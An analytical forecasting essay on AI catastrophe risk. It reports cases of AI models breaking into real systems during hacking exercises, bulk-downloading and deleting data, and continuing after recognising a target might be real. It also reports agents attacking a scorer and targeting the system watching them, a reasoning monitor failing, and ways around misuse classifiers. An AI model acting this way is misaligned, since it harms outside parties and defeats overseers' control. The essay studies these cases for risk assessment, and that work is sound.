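After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

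Anthropic describes four different incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It understood the company was real but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it realised they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the transcript. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's live database.

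Anthropic first called the incidents "closer to operational failures" because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation, but it withdrew that interpretation after studying Mythos 5 more closely. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had done so about 1% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic added signs that the target was real just before the model committed to the attack. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack about as often. Only an explicit statement that the system was live stopped the model from publishing the code by its original route.

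The model's progress also affected whether it stopped. A reminder to stay within the named systems made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Similarly, the UK institute found that Mythos Preview was more inclined to continue sabotage than to start it.

Anthropic now attributes the breaches to biased reasoning and recklessness, both of which it had seen before in milder forms. The breaches are therefore strong evidence that training can leave such a disposition in place and that careful testing can miss it. They are also evidence of slow detection, since about seven months passed before anyone found the January incident. Anthropic later tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had argued so persistently that nothing was real. The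 monitor failed for the same reason as the model, which shows how a flaw in a model can also weaken the monitoring meant to catch it.

The breaches provide less evidence about access, which the models got by accident, and none about concealment or teamwork, because each run involved a single model that made no attempt to hide what it did. They also don't show that a model would attack anyone without being told to hack something, which Anthropic considers unlikely in ordinary use. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

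METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate what caused the worst ones.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Testing seems to have worked in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Training had apparently produced a tendency to overstep again, and this time the company caught it before customers could use the model.

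The case does not test any of the later links. It is also weaker evidence than the other cases because it rests on press reports rather than a published investigation. Shelving a release does not remove the model from the company's own computers, where the most important access is. The public can hear only about the dispositions that tests catch, so one success is little evidence of how many they miss.

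### From intrusion to mass death

These incidents damaged computers and data. None of them tests the last step, in which a model's actions cause a global catastrophe, meaning more than 800 million deaths. Anthropic's eight pathways also stop before that step. METR, reviewing one of Anthropic's earlier reports, noted that the company defines them as intermediate outcomes that set up a later catastrophe. The pathways describe how a model might get into a position to do terrible harm, with little detail about the harm itself.

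Very few processes could kill on that scale. They include an engineered epidemic, a nuclear war, and a long collapse of food and power supplies. To start an epidemic, a model would have to get laboratory work done by hiring or deceiving people, or by controlling machines. According to Mowshowitz, people in biotechnology told Anthropic that physical bottlenecks had kept AI from speeding up their development cycle much so far. A model working in secret would face the same bottlenecks and have more trouble ordering supplies. Causing a war or an infrastructure collapse might take less equipment, but a great many people would be trying hard to stop it.

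The Mythos 5 incident illustrates some of the obstacles. To publish its code, the model needed an email account, which required a phone number, which required money. It spent hundreds of steps looking for a number and briefly tried to get funds. These attempts failed, but it persisted and eventually found a way around the problem. The repository removed the code within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check whether it is malicious. Defences outside the laboratory worked reasonably well in this case, though they faced only one model, which was not trying to hide.

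These obstacles are evidence about current models. Anthropic warns that models with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm if they came to carry out most research in key fields, including AI, because they would then control technology that nobody else understood. A model in that position would not need to get past obstacles such as a phone check. The last link therefore depends heavily on how capable models become and how much work people hand over to them, and the incidents so far provide almost no evidence about it.

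### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, these were ordinary engineering failures. Engineers have long run test scripts against the wrong server by mistake. In these cases, the companies told models to hack something, switched off the usual safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that the safeguard classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three it has studied closely. OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. The models also showed no sign of a larger plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the remedy is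 better isolation and monitoring, and the companies have begun to install both.

On the other reading, the incidents are early forms of what people have feared for years: a capable model that, without hating anyone, pursues a narrow goal by means nobody wanted and treats oversight as an obstacle. The 700 agents that attacked a company to find out how a scorer works fit that description. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the agents kept coordinating even after they had the answers, and turned their attention to the system that might catch them cheating. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

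The engineering reading explains well how the models got access. It does not explain why Mythos 5 continued after acknowledging that its target might be real, and isolation is a poor remedy inside a company that gives its models access on purpose. Newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test does not show what they would do in a real one.

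Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents, Axios reported, which is a sensible direction. The incidents justify higher estimates of the chances that a bad disposition survives training, that tests miss it and that people react too late, but they barely change the estimate for the step to mass death. A model that used its access to pursue something other than its assigned task would be much stronger evidence for the second reading. Anthropic found no sign of that in its own incidents. The closest case so far is the OpenAI agents' long campaign against the scorer, but those agents were only trying to pass the test.

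## How people could use a developer's model to cause catastrophe

People can misuse a model that works exactly as its developer designed it. For misuse to cause a catastrophe, a person or group that wants mass death, or is willing to risk it, must first get access to a model. They must get useful help from it that they couldn't have found elsewhere. They must then carry out the attack, and the harm must spread until it has killed more than 800 million people.

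Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much access to a model improves what people can do. If N groups attempt an attack each year, and the model raises each group's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, it adds about N × (p₁ − p₀) successful attacks a year. To use invented figures, if 20 groups attempt an attack each year and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If one successful attack in 1,000 killed a tenth of humanity, the model would add a 0.002% risk of such a catastrophe each year. This result is probably too low because the formula treats N as fixed, and some people may attempt an attack only after hearing that a model can help.

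Intent is the hardest link to quantify. Few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, and most of those who do lack the training. Governments employ trained scientists, but a government that released a contagious disease would put its own population at risk. Even so, several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

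The people who ask a model for help may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A government can also accidentally lose control of a pathogen it never means to use.

### Why biology comes first

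Bombs and poisons kill roughly in proportion to how much attackers make and deliver, but a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attackers stop. A small group could therefore, in principle, use one to kill on a scale that otherwise only nuclear powers could. For this reason Mowshowitz, in his commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, agrees with prioritizing pathogens that could cause a pandemic over chemical weapons.

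*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which a group of 89 superforecasters and a group of 80 experts both ranked biology below AI and nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe or extinction. But the tournament treated AI and biology as separate causes, so its ranking does not show which kind of AI misuse is the most dangerous.

### What forecasters expect of human-caused epidemics

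In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar estimates.

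Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate for 2028 is now 1.5%.

A later survey suggests otherwise. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question, and their median answer was still 0.3%. The respondents may have taken o3's result as a sign that the test was easier than people had thought. Their answers also varied widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

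In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place: AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

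Together these measures removed about 90% of the increase. But a developer controls only the first, so even one that does everything right depends on DNA suppliers to refuse suspicious orders.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

These forecasts depend on how much a model helps someone with little laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory with almost no instruction. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best large language models (LLMs) of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

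The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A gap of one person is very little evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both modest hindrance and considerable help.

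The participants' partial progress suggests that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of those without it. But the models often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

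Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in the physical work. Zhang also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give, which better software or more practice might change.

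The laboratory results surprised most forecasters. Before seeing them, Parry and colleagues' panel had expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the results. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

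They also said their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. AI would then make people five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but the forecast risk would only roughly double, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices large uplift. It is weaker evidence about current models, since the ones it tested are now more than a year old. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, but could spend more than eight weeks on the attack. The trial also did not include trained scientists, who can tell when a model has given them a wrong answer.

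### From an epidemic to a tenth of humanity

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would have to be 8,000 times as deadly to kill 800 million. Estimates of AI's effect mostly concern events near the bottom of that range. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI added ten percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. A study of the operational side of such an attack also found significant effects. An epidemic that killed two million people would be terrible, but it would have to be 400 times as deadly to reach the 800 million deaths that count as a global catastrophe.

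To kill a tenth of humanity, a pathogen would have to be very deadly and very contagious, and keep spreading while governments closed borders and laboratories rushed to make vaccines. No known pathogen obviously fits, so the most plausible route is to create a new one, which would take a well-funded group of specialists.

Anthropic estimated this route in its August report, and Mowshowitz relays the figures. It gives each capable group, such as a state weapons programme, a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to create something much worse than Covid-19. An attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use, deliberate or accidental, within a decade. Anthropic's totals run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz asks how many groups it has in mind. Ten would reproduce both totals:

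10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50

The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, although no single input varies by more than a factor of ten. Mowshowitz thinks even the top, about 0.2% a year, is too low. He notes that Anthropic itself considers it likely that someone is already making an attempt, and he finds the chance of use implausibly small given how often things escape from laboratories. On the first point, if all ten groups were already trying, the upper figure would rise from about 2% to 20% per decade.

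A weapon much deadlier than Covid-19 might still kill less than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people. Anthropic expects potential damage at least ten times that of Covid-19, but considers it implausible that a pathogen alone could cause extinction. Counts of excess deaths put Covid-19's toll at 20 million or more, and ten times 20 million is 200 million, a quarter of 800 million. A forecaster who uses Anthropic's estimates therefore also needs to estimate the chance that the worst weapons would be several times worse than that, and there is hardly any evidence on which to base that estimate.

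### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk according to who would need a model's help. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns existing weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It describes this threshold as probably crossed.

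The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and well-resourced teams. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such teams. According to The Next Web, Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and held in August 2026 that its models may give the relevant groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, such models could have met the old one.

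It looks bad to narrow a threshold just as the models approach it, and Mowshowitz objects that the new wording leaves out other ways AI could help with a new weapon. But he notes that Anthropic put very strict classifiers on its newest models anyway. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, even though this prevented a good deal of legitimate use. He expects developers to act on how dangerous a model seems to them, whether or not it crosses the formal threshold. A forecaster should likewise take "below CB-2" as a description of what the models could do when Anthropic tested them, not as a reason to put the risk near zero.

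Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of the case for this conclusion rests on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They judged that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a good sense of its own uncertainty. Mowshowitz doubts that the model's weak strategic judgement is very reassuring, because a team of specialists may be missing only one piece of technical knowledge and could supply the strategy itself.

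According to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic rates the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Much of this depends on classifiers, so the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms matters. Details in The Next Web make the lapse look worse than a forgotten setting. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers CB-1 covers. Before April 2026, someone who wanted unfiltered answers could probably have got them by taking a contractor job testing the model for dangerous answers.

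Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had either good or bad purposes.

This is fairly strong evidence that no amateur used the gap to plan an attack, but weaker evidence about professionals, who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and believes other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist.

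In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out, but it found out only because someone outside the company tipped it off.

### Cyberattack

The evidence that models help attackers is much stronger for cyberattacks than for attacks with biological viruses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That level is for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its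 first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Criminals and spies already get a lot of help from weaker models. In its account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, whose AI agents kept rewriting its malware until security products no longer detected it. Another attacker, probably connected to the extortion group ShinyHunters, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. None of these attackers used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

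Nobody is known to have died in these attacks, partly because spies want to stay hidden and extortionists want their victims alive and able to pay. But even an attacker who wanted mass death would have trouble causing it with software alone. Shutting down a power grid or a water system can kill people, but mostly in one region and mostly if the failure lasts. Malicious software can spread by itself, but engineers can isolate machines, restore backups and go back to manual controls. To kill a tenth of humanity this way, an attacker would have to keep power, water or food supplies down across several continents for months despite those efforts.

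A cyberattack would more plausibly cause a global catastrophe indirectly. An attack on military systems could start a nuclear war if a government mistook it for the opening of a first strike. An intruder could steal research on dangerous pathogens, or the weights of a more capable model. Each of these routes requires further steps with their own probabilities. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main catastrophic risks in its report, apparently because it does not think they are catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz understands the argument but finds the omission odd, and thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risks.

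A forecaster can accept both views by attributing a large share of the risk of major harm events (the first of the three nested questions) to cyberattacks, but a much smaller share of the risk of global catastrophe (the second).

### A guarded service, stolen weights and open weights

Most people use a frontier model through the developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, keep records and ban accounts. These controls have some effect. Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers had restricted that work to its weakest models, which offered little more than clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher, or anyone else in its five biological cases, intended harm.

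The same cases show how users can get around one company's controls, by switching to a more permissive model or returning after a ban. After Anthropic blocked the request for help with a chikungunya grant application, it traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to US models. The platform's developers had built a feature that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

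Classifiers also have trouble with work that could be used for good or harm. In about an hour, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

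Banning users does not undo the help a model has already given them. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for missiles, but by then the group had built a set of simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Someone who steals the weights escapes all these controls and can use the model for as long as they like. But stealing the weights is much harder than opening an account, and running a frontier model takes a lot of expensive hardware, so the most likely thief is a government. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's security standard still does not try to cover attacks by nation-states. Governments gain least from help with known weapons, because their scientists can already make them, so theft matters most for the new weapons that CB-2 covers. Theft would also matter for known weapons if the thief passed the weights on or lost them to somebody else.

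*Open weights* are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Attackers don't need to steal them, and a lone attacker can use them as freely as a government can, because anyone with the right equipment can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. However, the best open models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones.

The likely attackers differ by route. The main concern with novices is that they will use open models or exploit gaps in guarded services. The trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to this because its participants used models without safety classifiers. With states, the main concern is that they will steal models or use covert accounts, and there is no comparable trial. An attacker can also combine routes. One researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to military institutions, used Claude to write software for choosing air-defence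 targets, then connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could neither see the second model nor switch it off.

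## How fast the risk could rise within a few years

Misuse and misalignment both become more dangerous as models become more capable, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from existing models. A forecaster who applies this year's estimated hazard rate to every year through 2030 assumes that the models of 2030 will be no more dangerous than this year's.

The table shows how much this assumption matters. Each row starts with a hazard rate of 0.01% in 2027 and multiplies it by a fixed factor every year. All the inputs are invented.

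| Yearly growth of the hazard rate | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Risk over four years | Part of it in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| Doubles | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.15% | 53% |
| Triples | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.27% | 0.4% | 67% |
| Rises ninefold | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.81% | 7.29% | 8.1% | 89% |

If the rate triples every year, the four-year risk is ten times what it would be at a constant rate, and about two thirds of it falls in 2030. Only one fortieth falls in 2027, so the forecaster would learn almost nothing from a first year without a catastrophe. A fifth year would add 0.81 percentage points, which would about triple the total.

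The ninefold row shows how faster progress could affect the hazard rate. If the rate triples with each year of progress at the old pace, and developers start progressing twice as fast, the rate will rise ninefold each year because it will triple twice.

For small rates, a first-year rate *h* that grows by a factor *g* each year gives a total over *n* years of about

h × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

Doubling *h* doubles the four-year total, while doubling *g* from 3 to 6 multiplies it by about six and a half. So *g* deserves at least as much of forecasters' attention as *h*, which they tend to argue about.

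Nobody can measure *g* directly, because there have been no catastrophes to count. Growth in capability is the usual substitute, but it is a rough one. The hazard rate could jump when models reach a certain level of skill in biology, or fall because a developer fixes a problem, as when Anthropic's newer models sought outside credentials less often.

### What the measures of capability show

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Over four years, the faster rate would multiply the horizon by about 4,100, compared with about 116 at the slower rate.

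The measure has stopped working for the best models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When the model solves most of the longest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate by many hours. At one doubling every four months, the two ends of that interval are nearly eleven months of progress apart, so the measure can't show whether progress has sped up since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

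The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is more robust because it combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes models it has never released. METR examined those scores during eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

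That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. METR lists reasons it may have overestimated or underestimated the speed-up. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison, and the index favours tasks with checkable answers. On the other hand, some of the growth rates have risen further recently,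 and models' effects in real use have sometimes grown faster than their scores.

Overall, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to give diminishing returns and progress had depended so heavily on computing power. The conclusion deserves some extra weight because it goes against what METR expected. To an outsider, it seems fairly secure that progress has accelerated, but the size of the acceleration is less certain and greatly affects the results in the table above.

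### How much of the research AI does

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) as the cause of the acceleration. Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

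Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index may count a lot of unimportant work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life" there.

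AI mostly speeds up research by helping people do it. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

### METR's two reviews

METR has twice reviewed the section on the danger of automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models.

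METR found in May that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey covered only 16 people, its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a no. The most serious problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before it automated all of it.

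METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The lack of reports was reasonable evidence for a model the public had been using for months, but it would not help in assessing a model the company never releases, since the public couldn't see what that model can do.

By August, Anthropic had such a model in Model 2. Axios reported that Anthropic said in its next risk report that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) describes a 186-page document in which the early-warning threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not produced a sustained doubling.

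The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high. KSL reported that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation,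 said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised that the company would provide its own analysis of where it stands against that policy.

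For a forecaster, the reviews matter most for what they imply about *g*. In February Anthropic argued from a survey that the danger was remote, and nine months later an outside group with far better access thought the warning point might already have passed. Whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03 hardly matters, because no one can measure the pace of research that precisely and the hazard rate will not change abruptly at two.

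### Why faster research could be dangerous

Careful outside review takes time. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR published its assessment of the mid-July models on 5 November, by which time Anthropic had at least two newer ones. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If the interval between models shrinks further, a careful outside review will describe models that the company has already stopped relying on.

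Automated research also gives models more access. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff already use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, autonomous agent work, and generating data. A misaligned model doing this work could plant a backdoor or poison a successor's training data. Having a person check every step slows the research, and the faster the research goes, the more progress the company gives up by requiring those checks.

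AI capabilities could also rise suddenly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at today's pace happening within months. This would happen through a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Each improvement makes researchers faster, but the next one is usually harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second.

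Suppose the first step up in capability takes 12 months (the numbers are again invented). If the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty, so that each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, the next three steps take 9 months, just under 7, and about 5. If the difficulty grows faster, so that each step takes a quarter longer than the one before, the next two take 15 months and nearly 19. Developers on these two paths would look much alike for the first year or so. After 46 months, the accelerating one would have just completed its eleventh step, and the other would have completed three.

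AI could also speed up safety research, which might keep the hazard rate from rising as fast as capability. I expect safety research to gain less than capability research, though nobody has measured the difference. METR found the doubling on well-specified tasks, but whether a model has a hidden aim is not a well-specified question, and there is no answer key for grading attempts to answer it.

### What could hold it back

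In informal polls on the company's chat system, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's models are not improving 12 times as fast, and simple arithmetic shows how both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

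1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

With *s* at 55%, a figure chosen for illustration, the result is about 2. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the result would only rise to 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as ever. (The staff may also just be overestimating. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.)

The remaining work includes waiting. Brinsa notes that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can yield nothing worth keeping. More ideas also increase demand for the same chips. People still have to choose which question to pursue next. They can also choose to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to do in September.

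METR looked for such limits in algorithms, data, and the compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The 12 months from November 2026 also cover less than the first year of a window that runs to the end of 2030. A chip shortage in 2029 would be consistent with METR's findings and would come just when the hazard rate in the table becomes large.

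### Fast and slow forecasts

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that AI will be able to do research and development entirely on its own by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). The Indian Express reported that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away.

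Forecasters who expect slower progress give more weight to diminishing returns. METR said in its pilot study that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on hard projects lasting months "in under a decade", which could easily mean after 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

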